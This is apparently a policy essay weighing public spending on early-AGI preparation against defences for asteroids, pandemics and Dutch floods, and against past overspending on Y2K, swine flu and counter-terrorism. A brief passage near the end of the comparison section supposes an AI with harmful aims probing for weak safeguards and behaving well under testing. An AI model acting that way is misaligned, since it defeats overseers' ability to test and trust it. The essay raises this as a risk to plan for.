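Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to be written, published and widely read. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. Starting a research field can take longer and still be worthwhile. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

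Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that most people should still focus on short timelines. He thinks the same effort does more good if AI comes early, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, the world will have changed less by the time AI arrives, and the risk is higher. He also thinks work aimed at early dates is usually still useful if AI comes later, while the reverse is less true.

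Part of their disagreement is about probability. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. At that probability, a five-year project keeps only half its value. The two forecasts are about slightly different events, since AI could automate its own research some time before it transforms the world.

Forethought's note on leverage suggests that the date to prepare for depends on whether someone is offering work or money. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Experienced researchers can start at once, so their work against AI takeover probably has the most leverage if the date is early. Donors should think more about dates around 2035, because a year or two is too little time to train the people and set up the organisations needed to spend tens of billions of dollars well. If the date is later, donors might also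 be able to pay for AI systems that do the research, which would be much easier to expand than a human workforce.

The note also gives a reason to favour 2035 that has nothing to do with preparation. It estimates that the future would be 30% to 50% better if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, provided that AI doesn't take over. The note acknowledges that estimates made on another day might have favoured 2027, so this result deserves little weight.

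Both 2027 and 2035 fall within the ten years in question, so the disagreement over the date affects what society should pay for more than whether it should pay at all. A government could pay today's experts to work on current systems while it trains the people it would need in the 2030s.

### Problems that later AI can't solve

Someone might prefer to let AI do the preparing. If superintelligent AI does what people ask, it can help with the remaining problems, and if it doesn't, solving those problems in advance won't have helped. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster, and they see little point in preparing now for nanotechnology that would come late in a period of rapid progress. But they list several things that people can't leave until then:

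- **Dangers that come before the help.** A group could use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country. Stronger AI might arrive too late to undo this, and the same group might control it.
- **Rules that are being set now.** Countries are already negotiating over autonomous weapons, and their decisions could affect how many of these weapons they build later.
- **Slow human processes.** Institutions take years to build, officials need time to learn the subject, and the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken office years earlier.
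- **Bargains that depend on not knowing who will win.** The United States and China could each promise to share power if they developed superintelligence first. A guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources may be worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make the promise.
- **Access to the help itself.** Many civil servants who handle sensitive material can't easily use the best AI models. Governments may need to change procurement rules, secure the systems and train staff before AI can advise them in an emergency.

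The bargain between countries is the hardest of these to achieve, because the winner might break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises are very hard to make credible. Training officials and changing procurement rules are much easier, and both would be useful without AGI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think much of the preparation they recommend would cost little if it turned out to be unnecessary.

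### How preparation can do harm

Some preparation could make a catastrophe more likely. A country that warns that AGI is near may persuade its rivals to build it faster. Research that makes AI more reliable can also make it more profitable, which attracts investment. A programme that removed 5% of the danger from AGI but raised the chance of early AGI from 1% to 1.06% would do slightly more harm than good.

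Restrictions on rivals can have the same effect. In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns that limits on selling advanced chips to China may backfire by 2035, because they encourage China to build its own chip industry. The limits could slow China if AGI comes soon but help it if AGI comes later. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour compulsory testing before release, but say such rules would probably need international agreement. Otherwise the rules might give an advantage to countries that ignored them.

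Rules can also protect the largest companies from competition. If compulsory tests cost $20 million per model, a company worth $1 trillion could easily afford them, but a start-up with $30 million might have to give up. A government could reduce this problem by paying for the tests itself or by applying them only to the most powerful systems.

Badly aimed rules may cost a lot and miss the danger. A law that covers only models trained with huge amounts of computing power wouldn't cover a dangerous model trained with much less. Bengio agrees that rigid rules won't work well when AI is changing fast. He prefers laws that set out principles and let the regulator adapt, and cites American aviation regulation as an example. How well such laws work would depend on the regulator's skill, which is a problem if companies can afford to hire most of the experts.

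Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust probability estimates for AI catastrophe, made a broader case in 2025 for resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover, whatever the cause. They prefer this to restricting who can build or use powerful AI. They argue that restrictions are hard to enforce as AI gets cheaper to build, and that they concentrate power in a few companies. If everyone relies on the same few models, one fault can affect everyone. They also think many defences work better outside the model. For example, an email filter can block a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

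Their advice is strongest when the chance of early AGI is very low, since better software and faster detection of outbreaks are useful even if AGI doesn't arrive early. But an email filter can't stop an AI system that can get around every filter, and society can't recover from extinction. Anyone who thinks such a system has even a 1% chance of arriving within ten years has reason to also want a power to stop its development.

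A government could pass such a law and use it only in an emergency. Legislators would have to define the emergency narrowly and let courts review each order, because a government that can halt any company's AI could also use that power to protect its favourites or silence its critics.

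## Asteroids, pandemics and floods: what society pays against rare disasters

Mathers thinks that spending something on early AGI is no sillier than many other things that are obviously good. Governments already pay to guard against asteroids, pandemics and floods, so his claim can be checked against them. Each case raises the same five questions:

1. How likely is the event, and how does anyone know?
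2. How large would the loss be?
3. What does society spend each year?
4. How much does the spending reduce the risk?
5. What else does the money buy?

### Asteroids

Astronomers estimate how often asteroids hit Earth by counting craters and the asteroids whose orbits come near Earth's. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an asteroid one to ten kilometres wide hitting Earth in an average century at about 1 in 6,000. Such an impact could kill a large share of humanity. But astronomers have found about 95% of the asteroids of that size near Earth, and none of those will hit in the next hundred years. Only the undiscovered 5% could still hit in that time, so the chance for the coming century falls to about 1 in 120,000.

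The catalogue of smaller asteroids is much less complete. Astronomers have found fewer than half of the roughly 25,000 near-Earth asteroids more than 140 metres wide, each big enough to devastate a region, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. One of that size hits Earth about every 20,000 years.

NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find the rest. It will detect the heat asteroids give off, so it can see dark ones, and it can look closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can. In 2005, Congress told NASA to track such objects, and NASA plans to launch the telescope in September 2027.

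In its *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), NASA requested $304.2 million for planetary defence, with $266.3 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope and about $38 million for everything else. *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) reports that Congress then raised the telescope's funding to $300 million. If the other work got what NASA had requested, the 2026 total was about $338 million, or roughly a dollar per American.

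Politicians have protected this spending unusually well. The White House's 2027 request would cut NASA's science budget by 46% but keep the telescope, according to *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026). Dreier notes that it is one of a few missions close to launch that survived, so this may reflect timing as much as fear of asteroids. In May, a congressional committee proposed $283.7 million for the telescope (AGU, 2026).

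Finding an asteroid helps only if people can do something about it. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The mission cost a little over $300 million. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit from almost 12 hours by about half an hour. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. Neither asteroid was a threat to Earth. The test showed that a spacecraft can push an asteroid of that size, though a much larger one would need a much bigger push or many more years of warning.

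By the method this report has applied to AGI, planetary defence looks surprisingly expensive. A catastrophe that killed five-ninths of Americans would cost about $1,300 trillion at Shulman and Thornley's cautious value for a life. Ord puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid wider than a kilometre at 1 in 120,000 per century, or about 1 in 12 million a year. Even if every such impact were that deadly, removing all the remaining danger would be worth about $110 million a year to Americans, a third of what NASA spent on planetary defence in 2026.

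Smaller asteroids hardly change the result. Suppose one 140 metres wide kills everyone in an area of 10,000 square kilometres. Most of the Earth is sea or thinly populated land, so the average toll would be about 160,000. At one impact every 20,000 years, that averages eight deaths a year worldwide and far less than one in the United States.

Judging planetary defence by a single year is harsh, because a catalogue of orbits stays useful for decades after the telescope is paid for. NASA also planned for the yearly budget to fall to between $74 million and $84 million from 2028. Other countries benefit as well, and astronomers get new data about the solar system. Still, Americans pay for planetary defence with little complaint, although their own safety alone is a weak justification for it.

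Even Mathers' estimate of the risk from early AGI, 0.05% per decade or about 1 in 20,000 a year, is 600 times the remaining chance of a large asteroid impact. On his odds, an AI programme with NASA's asteroid budget would need to remove only 0.17% of the danger to prevent as many deaths on average as an asteroid programme that removed all of the impact risk. Matching asteroid defence is a low standard, because it does poorly in the calculation above. But anyone who thinks asteroid defence is sensible can't dismiss AGI preparation only because 0.05% is a small number. They need to argue that the estimate is wrong or that the preparation wouldn't work.

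### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In early 2025, astronomers had to decide what to do about 2024 YR4, an asteroid with a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. A telescope in Chile had spotted it on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed closest to Earth. Borzych (2025) reviewed the response for NASA in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, after interviewing 36 specialists and reading about 900 emails.

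The three centres that calculate impact risks, two in Europe and one in the United States, first put the chance of an impact at about 0.05%. This happens to equal the risk of catastrophe from early AGI on Mathers' odds, though the asteroid could at worst have destroyed a city. The centres checked one another's results and published them, and astronomers kept observing. Two or three asteroids a year reach this first level of concern, and more observations usually rule out an impact within days.

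This time the chance kept rising, which can happen even when an asteroid is going to miss. As a simplified example, suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, and that Earth is somewhere on that line. The chance of a hit is about 1%. Better observations then shorten the line to a third of its length. If Earth is still on it, the chance is now about 3%. Further observations shorten the line again, Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to nearly zero. Davide Farnocchia, who calculated the orbit for NASA, had worked out in January that the estimate had a 70% chance of passing 1%.

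It passed 1% in late January, the agreed threshold for formal warnings. NASA informed the White House, the emergency agency FEMA, the military and other departments. NASA also informed other governments through the United Nations, the first time the international warning network had done so outside an exercise.

One per cent was also the guideline for starting to plan a space mission against an asteroid of this size. The international group responsible met on 5 February and decided it was too early. Astronomers would be able to see the asteroid until April or May, so waiting would cause little delay and might show that no mission was needed. NASA also declined to publish a map of where the asteroid might hit, because the map would have drawn attention to particular places when the asteroid would probably miss Earth.

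The chance peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Two days later it was below 1%, and by 24 February it was 0.004%. Observations from the James Webb Space Telescope later put the width at about 60 metres. (There was still a chance of about 4% that the asteroid would hit the Moon, until further Webb observations ruled that out too, as IAWN's *2024 YR4* reported in March 2026.)

At least 63 observatories and other instruments supplied more than 500 published observations. Nearly all of these facilities already existed and had staff, so the extra cost was probably small. If each observation had cost $20,000, the total would have been about $10 million, roughly a thirtieth of the cost of DART. NASA and its European counterpart also considered using Lucy, a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter's asteroids, but dropped the idea because it was risky and expensive, and because telescopes on the ground could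 do as well.

A 3% chance of an impact that could at worst have destroyed a city led to more observations, warnings to officials and a postponed decision about a mission. The response was sensible, but it was cheap only because governments had spent decades building telescopes and agreeing on who should warn whom. Borzych writes that in earlier decades astronomers would have missed this asteroid or lost track of it before they knew its orbit.

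The preparations also had gaps. If the chance of impact had stayed above 1% when the asteroid faded from view, astronomers would have had to wait until 2028 for a better look. An informal team found that a spacecraft could in theory leave in December 2025 and reach the asteroid in February 2027, but Brent Barbee, the NASA engineer who led the analysis, said such a rapid mission isn't possible with current technology. In January, wildfires forced NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to shut down its server and most of the orbit analysts to leave their homes. Much of the work then depended on Farnocchia, who was in Idaho, and few people have the training to replace him.

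The people who decided to wait knew roughly when better evidence would arrive. A minister waiting for clearer evidence about AGI doesn't know when it will come, and people may disagree about what a new result means, as they did about METR's study of Anthropic. That makes waiting riskier for AGI, but the lesson about cheap groundwork still applies.

### Pandemics

Pandemics are far more likely than large impacts, and the last one was recent enough that economists have estimated its cost. Jones compares the danger from AI with what the US gave up to limit deaths from Covid-19. Shulman and Thornley use the pandemic to work out how much it would be worth paying to avoid another one.

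They use an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the yearly chance is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.8% would be worth 0.2% of $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year. The $16 trillion is probably too low, because the estimate dates from October 2020 and assumed 625,000 American deaths. The confirmed total is now above 1.2 million. Valuing the additional deaths at $7 million each would raise the cost of the pandemic to about $20 trillion and the value of lowering the risk to $40 billion a year.

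The pandemic defences in Shulman and Thornley's package, which include a national system to spot new germs in waste water, would cost about $30 billion a year. To pay for themselves through Covid-scale pandemics alone, they would have to lower the yearly chance of one by 0.19 percentage points, or 0.15 with the higher death toll. Shulman and Thornley think a fall of 0.2 points, a fifth of the risk, "seems easily achievable". They may be right, but they don't show it, and if such a pandemic does $16 trillion of damage, the benefit of that fall would barely exceed the cost. Preventing smaller outbreaks and far worse ones would add to the benefit.

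They prefer this argument because it rests on how often pandemics have happened, not on a forecast of something unprecedented. That is an advantage over the case for preparing for AGI, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. If there has been one such pandemic in a hundred years, the usual 95% confidence interval for the yearly chance runs from about 0.03% to nearly 6%. Cutting the risk by a fifth could then be worth anything from $0.8 billion to about $180 billion a year. From the historical record, we can rule out a chance of zero, but we can't tell whether the right budget is closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

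American governments have spent much less than this calculation would justify. In September 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the Biden administration published a plan to spend about $65 billion on preparing for pandemics over seven to ten years, and asked Congress for at least $15 billion to start. The House of Representatives passed a bill with a smaller sum, but the Senate didn't pass it, and the law that replaced it in 2022 didn't include the money. The administration then asked for $88.2 billion over five years in its 2023 budget, but Congress didn't grant that either. It continued to fund older programmes, such as the national stockpile of medicines, at a total of a few billion dollars a year.

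Since then the federal government has cut back some of its preparations. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Companies had used mRNA technology to make Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year, so it would be especially useful against a new virus. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization, which shares warnings of outbreaks between countries. The Super Intelligence Force has asked for advice on biosecurity, but this would not replace factories that can make vaccines.

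This history makes it harder to defend AGI spending on the grounds that governments routinely insure against rare disasters. Congress refused to pay for better pandemic defences within two years of a pandemic that had killed more than a million Americans. It has been proportionally more generous with asteroid defence, although asteroids have killed hardly anyone. Asteroid defence is cheap, and people don't associate it with the dispute over masks. If the case for pandemic spending is sound, then government budgets are a poor guide to which risks deserve money, and a small budget for AGI isn't evidence that the danger is small.

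### Dutch floods

About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and the Dutch have written the acceptable chance of a flood into law. The modern system began after a storm in 1953 broke the dykes in the south-west and killed more than 1,800 people. The government set up a commission to decide how high to build the new defences, and the mathematician David van Dantzig approached the question by weighing costs against benefits. He published the method in 1956 in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*.

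Higher dykes cost more to build but make floods rarer. In a simplified version of his method, the government should choose the height that makes this total as small as possible:

total cost = c × h + (P × L) ÷ d

Here h is the extra height in metres and c is the cost of each metre. P is the yearly chance of a flood at that height, L is the loss if one happens, and d is the yearly discount rate. P × L is the average loss per year, and dividing it by d gives the present value of that loss every year for ever.

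Van Dantzig assumed that each additional metre lowers the chance of a flood by the same proportion. If a is the rate at which it falls, building slightly higher saves a × P × L ÷ d per metre. The government should keep building until that saving equals the cost, c. The best yearly chance of a flood is therefore:

P = (c × d) ÷ (a × L)

Suppose raising a dike by a metre costs €500 million and makes floods ten times rarer (so a is about 2.3), and the discount rate is 3%. The best yearly chance of flooding to aim for is then about 1 in 7,700 if a flood would do €50 billion of damage, and about 1 in 300 if it would do €2 billion. These inputs are invented, but they show why a country might protect a large city much better than farmland without treating farmers unfairly.

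For the most populated part of the coast, the commission chose defences that could withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. Since 2017, the law has instead set standards for the yearly chance that each stretch of the defences fails, ranging from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 for nearly all stretches. These standards are based partly on cost-benefit analysis, which now puts a monetary value on deaths as well as on damage to property. But whatever the result of that analysis, nobody who lives behind the dykes should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year. The standards are stricter still where a flood could kill many people at once or damage something vital.

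Some of the defences don't meet these standards yet, and the deadline is 2050. The national government and the regional water boards spend very roughly €1 billion to €2 billion a year on the defences and related work, such as supplying fresh water. That is about €55 to €110 for each of the country's 18 million inhabitants, compared with the one dollar each American pays for defence against asteroids.

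The Dutch can set a budget this way because engineers know roughly how much safer another metre makes a dyke, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for AGI. The same gap made Jones's model so sensitive to the shape of its curve. In van Dantzig's formula, if the true value of a is a tenth of what the government assumes, the flood risk worth accepting is ten times as high. The size of the loss matters just as much, but it is usually easier to estimate.

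An estimated chance of 1 in 10,000 a year is also less certain than it looks. The Dutch have detailed measurements of sea level for little more than a century, so nobody has observed how often a storm that extreme occurs. Statisticians fit a curve to the storms that did happen and extend it far beyond them. Rising seas also make the old measurements less useful for predicting future floods. Flood engineers are extrapolating, as AGI forecasters are, but from tides and storms whose physics they understand.

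### The three cases beside early AGI

| Question | Asteroids | Pandemics | Dutch floods | Early AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely, and how known? | About 1 in 1.2 million per decade for those over 1 km, from a nearly complete catalogue | About 10% per decade for one as bad as Covid-19, from very few past cases | Legal limits mostly between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000 a year, from measurements and models | Catastrophe: 1% per decade, or 0.05% on Mathers' odds, from judgement |
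| How large a loss? | Up to billions of deaths | At least $16 trillion in the US | Billions of euros, and possibly thousands of deaths | Possibly five billion deaths or more |
| What is spent each year? | About $340 million by NASA in 2026 | A few billion dollars in the US; a $30 billion programme would be worth considering | Roughly €1 billion to €2 billion | $1 billion to $2.5 billion from donors and public institutes |
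| How much does spending help? | Telescopes settle most alarms; one deflection test succeeded | Shulman and Thornley assume it could remove a fifth of the risk | Engineers can estimate the effect of each metre | Unknown; for the US, $10 billion must remove 0.15% of a 1% risk or 3% of a 0.05% risk |
| What else does it buy? | Astronomy | Fewer ordinary infections, safer laboratories | Fresh water, usable land | Defences against cyberattacks and disease, more reliable software |

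The table supports Mathers' comparison as far as the odds are concerned. A 0.05% chance of catastrophe in a decade is small, but societies pay to prevent disasters that are less likely and would kill far fewer people. AGI does worst on the fourth question. In the other cases, people have already moved an asteroid, developed vaccines or raised dykes, so they can estimate roughly what doing it again would achieve.

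### How far the comparison goes

All four kinds of protection are public goods. A dyke protects even a neighbour who refused to pay for it, so the Dutch water boards collect taxes instead of relying on donations. The same reasoning supports public money for AGI preparation if the preparation works.

The possible losses are also too large for private insurance. An insurer can pay for one burnt house out of the premiums on thousands of others, but a disaster that destroys everything at once leaves nobody to pay the claims. Society therefore has to rely more on prevention.

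Preparing for these disasters also takes years. NEO Surveyor will launch 22 years after Congress gave NASA the job, and the Dutch gave themselves more than 30 years to meet the 2017 standards. If AGI comes within ten years, society has less time than either of these efforts takes, so some of the most ambitious projects to prepare for it might finish too late.

The comparison is weakest on the evidence for the odds, because estimates for AGI rest on judgement rather than on the physical records used for asteroids and floods. Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates the most speculative of those they use, because nuclear weapons and engineered germs already exist and AGI doesn't. Farnocchia could predict how his own estimate for the asteroid 2024 YR4 was likely to change. A few weeks of observations then settled the question for everyone, but no observation short of AGI's arrival could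 do the same for AGI.

Weak evidence counts against any budget that depends on a precise probability. Van Dantzig's method would be almost meaningless for AGI, because people could get nearly any answer by choosing the inputs. Weak evidence counts much less against a modest hedge, because if there is even a one-in-ten chance that the risk of catastrophe is 1%, the average risk is at least 0.1%. It is also a reason to pay for better evidence before funding a large programme.

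The other important difference is that people are building AI and could stop, whereas no law can change an asteroid's orbit. In one way this makes AGI preparation more promising, because an enforceable rule could stop a company from training a dangerous system, and writing the rule would cost far less than a spacecraft. Pandemics lie in between, since governments can make laboratories safer but can't directly stop a virus from jumping from bats to people.

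It also means that money may be the wrong remedy. Companies and governments expect to profit from AGI, so an attempt to slow it will meet opposition, whereas nobody profits from an asteroid impact. Clumsy preparation for AGI could even speed up a race between countries, while searching for asteroids doesn't make an impact more likely. Flood defences carry a somewhat similar risk, because a higher dyke encourages people to build behind it, which increases the loss if it breaks. Good policy could therefore achieve more on AGI than on asteroids, but bad policy could also do more harm.

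Unlike water pressing on a dyke, an AI system with harmful aims might deliberately look for the weakest part of people's safeguards, and behave well while they tested it. A successful test therefore proves less than DART's did. This is a reason to expect each dollar spent preparing for AGI to achieve less than a dollar spent on dykes, and to avoid depending on a single safeguard.

Finally, because people are building AI, somebody other than the taxpayer could pay for the precautions. No company creates the risk from asteroids, so NASA can't charge one for a telescope, but a government could charge AI companies for testing their models, much as the Dutch water boards tax the people whose land they keep dry. That would weaken the case for paying out of general taxation, but not the case for preparing.

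## False alarms and overspending

Governments and companies have also spent heavily to prepare for disasters that never came. Sceptics can point to the year 2000 computer problem, the American swine flu programme of 1976 and the growth of counter-terrorism after 2001. In each case people acted on a danger they couldn't measure well, and critics later said they had done far too much.

### The year 2000 computer problem

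Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. By the late 1990s many people expected widespread failures on 1 January 2000, even in the chips that control lifts and air navigation. The most alarmed people stored water and tinned food. People did not agree on how likely a disaster was. Officials mostly assumed that unrepaired systems would fail, and argued about how bad the results would be.

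The economist John Quiggin had argued in the Australian press that people were exaggerating the danger from Y2K. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) gives the usual estimates of the cost: A$12 billion in Australia and up to US$500 billion worldwide, or roughly 1.5% of a year's world output. These totals are shaky. The Australian national government's own programme cost about A$544 million, and Quiggin doubts that the rest of the economy, which was less thorough, spent 20 times as much. In New Zealand, consultants estimated in 1997 that the bill would be $250 million to $450 million, but nobody later added up the actual spending, according to Chris Barton in the New Zealand Herald. Many firms also bought new computers they would soon have needed anyway.

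Very little went wrong, though there were some real faults. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, for example, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But no country suffered the breakdown that people had feared, and the officials in charge credited the repairs.

Quiggin's best evidence against them comes from countries that did much less. Italy's official committee first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only their critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and the American and Australian governments made plans to evacuate embassy staff from some of the unprepared countries. These countries had no serious failures either.

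Defenders replied that such countries had fewer computers, or had borrowed American solutions. Quiggin answers that Italy had many computers, that countries with older systems should have fared worse, and that if borrowing worked, Australia could have borrowed too. The point about borrowing is stronger than he allows. Once an American company had repaired a program it sold everywhere, its Italian customers were as safe as its American ones, but somebody had to pay for the repair. Borrowing doesn't explain, however, why the programs Italian firms had written for themselves caused so little trouble.

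Small American businesses provide similar evidence. In surveys before the end of 1999, more than 70% of companies said they had already experienced date faults, yet they had fixed them so quickly that the public hardly noticed. The bug was real, but for most systems, waiting for a fault and then repairing it was enough.

Quiggin thinks people could have worked this out by the middle of 1999. Gartner, a consultancy, had estimated that 35% of the failures would come during 1999, as companies began using dates in the next financial year. No critical system had failed, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. That is slightly too confident, because a year without failures is statistically compatible with an expected number as high as three, which would imply five or six failures in 2000. Even that many would hardly have justified checking nearly every computer in the country.

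The dispute is mostly about whether the last part of the spending was worthwhile. Suppose that repairing critical systems cost $100 billion and removed 90% of the danger, while repairing everything else cost $400 billion and removed the other 10%. The critical repairs would be worthwhile if the expected damage was above about $110 billion, but the rest only if it was above $4 trillion. Someone who puts the expected damage between those figures can believe that the danger was real and that most of the money was wasted.

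Y2K spending had side benefits. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports that the Australian Treasury thought the new technology might raise productivity, and saw lost confidence among businesses and consumers as the greatest immediate threat. Rankin (2000) claimed within a week, in the New Zealand newspaper column *Rankin On Thursday*, that the benefits had exceeded the costs. But no government properly checked whether they had. Australia's final report was 17 pages long and didn't compare the two. As Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* 25 years later, hardly anyone has changed their mind.

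### Swine flu in 1976

Early in 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. He had swine flu, which experts linked to the 1918 pandemic that had killed about half a million Americans. Thirteen other recruits had been ill with it, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught it. Yet doctors found no sign of it spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

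*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of a new health secretary who wanted to learn from the episode, reconstructs what officials did next. On 10 March, expert advisers met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't discuss these figures. Few expected it to be as deadly as in 1918, partly because doctors now had antibiotics. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a 2% chance of a 2% chance is very small (one in 2,500).

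Officials dropped the odds from the advice as it moved up through the government. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Five days after the experts met, the health secretary told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". The secretary had asked for the probability, and an official had told him it was unknown. He later explained that this had to mean more than zero, and that any probability above zero was enough to act on if there was time.

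President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone, and Congress provided $135 million. Disputes over who would pay for any injuries helped delay the first injections until 1 October. More than 40 million people then received the vaccine in about ten weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The pandemic never came, and on 16 December the government suspended the programme because of evidence that the vaccine could cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, an immune attack on the nerves that often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. Health officials now put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases in all.

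Many people in Washington remembered the programme as a fiasco. Neustadt and Fineberg call it a qualified success in some respects, such as the system that detected the side effect, but they criticise officials for deciding more in March than they had to. Manufacturers needed an early order because they grow flu vaccine in eggs, but officials could have decided later whether to inject it. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead, but according to a reporter who was there, nobody answered.

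The CDC's staff argued against storing the vaccine because it took two weeks to work, while flu could cross the country by plane in days. Fear of blame was another reason not to store it. One health official warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

The decision to order the vaccine can be judged separately with a rough calculation, which assumes that a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans and the vaccine would have saved half of them. At a 2% chance of a pandemic, the lowest estimate, the programme would save 1,000 lives on average, at about $135,000 each in the money of the time. Ordering the vaccine was reasonable even on that estimate.

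If storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared would have halved the number of lives it could save, from 50,000 to 25,000, then at a 2% chance of a pandemic, waiting would have led to 500 more deaths on average. Vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and perhaps 100 deaths. On the March odds, even someone who knew about this side effect could have favoured vaccinating at once. Below a chance of about 0.4%, waiting would have been better. By October, months had passed without a new outbreak, but officials had never agreed on how low the odds would have to fall before they stopped the programme.

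### Counter-terrorism after 2001

In November 2001, American intelligence officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists a few weeks before the 11 September attacks. According to the journalist Ron Suskind in a PBS NewsHour interview, *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb, the government had to "treat it as a certainty" when deciding how to respond. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) reports that Suskind also thought Cheney would apply this reasoning to Iraq.

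George Tenet, then director of the CIA, remembered milder words. In his version, quoted in *Terror, Security, and Money* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011), Cheney said that officials had to "pursue it as if it were true". That could be a sensible rule for investigations, which are fairly cheap and may settle the question, but it would be a terrible rule for setting budgets or starting wars.

To see why, take the $5 trillion that a nuclear explosion in the middle of New York might cost, and a programme that would halve the risk:

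| | Chance taken as 1% a year | Chance taken as 100% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $50 billion | $5 trillion |
| Most that halving the risk is worth per year | $25 billion | $2.5 trillion |

The second budget is a hundred times the first, and more than the federal government spent in 2001. No country could afford to treat several such risks this way. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) also objects that nearly anything has a 1% chance of happening, and that the administration obviously didn't treat every such threat as certain. The doctrine therefore let officials ignore analysis they disliked.

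The same mistake would be very expensive for AGI. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuations, a programme that removes 0.15% of the risk of catastrophe is worth about $10 billion to Americans if that risk is 1%. If Americans treated the catastrophe as certain, they would pay nearly $1 trillion for the same programme.

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart also tested what the United States actually spent. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, estimate that spending on counter-terrorism at home rose by about $75 billion a year after 2001, from $25 billion. They assume that the extra money halved the risk. It would then be worth its cost only if, without any counter-terrorism measures, the country would have suffered one of these every year:

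- 300 attacks as costly as the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 ($500 million each)
- 30 as costly as the London bombings of 2005 ($5 billion each)
- 0.75 as costly as those of 11 September ($200 billion each), or three every four years.

Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or carrying out violence in the United States in the 12 years after 2001. The attackers killed 19 people. More plots would have succeeded without the increase in security spending, but Mueller and Stewart think few of them could have done $500 million of damage. They conclude that the increase was probably too large.

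They don't reject all counter-terrorism spending. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on it, which would be worthwhile if it removed 90% of the risk and an attack as costly as 11 September would otherwise happen at least once every 60 years. They accept that some people might find that rate plausible. Stronger cockpit doors also seemed worth their cost.

Mueller and Stewart's figures for ordinary attacks are uncertain. In 2011 they estimated the losses from an attack like the failed Times Square bombing at $100 million and put the break-even point at 1,667 attacks a year. In 2014 they raised the estimated losses to $500 million. With either estimate, the number of attacks needed to justify the spending is implausibly high. The nuclear case is harder to dismiss, because a 3% yearly chance of a $5 trillion explosion would justify the whole $75 billion. Mueller and Stewart think the real chance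 is far lower, and add that someone who fears a nuclear attack should spend the money on preventing one rather than on guarding ordinary buildings.

The precautions also did harm. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that delays and extra costs at airports led people to drive instead of fly, causing at least 500 additional road deaths a year.

### Judging a hedge by what happened

A precaution that goes unused, like the hospital's generator, wasn't necessarily a mistake. A list of false alarms also leaves out the warnings that people wrongly ignored, so it can't show whether governments usually prepare too much.

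But people in charge of a precautionary programme can abuse this defence. If nothing happens, they can say the programme worked, and if something does, they can say it should have been bigger, so no outcome counts against the spending. Quiggin saw this after the year 2000, and the journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, made the same complaint about politicians and terrorism.

A government could avoid both mistakes by writing down, before it spends anything, the odds of catastrophe it assumes, how much it expects to lower them, and what results within two or three years would make it cut the budget. For AGI, it might check whether outside testers find dangerous faults that the companies missed, or whether officials in a rehearsal can order a company to stop within a day. However, an agency will prefer tests it expects to pass, and passing them is weak evidence that it would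 prevent a catastrophe.

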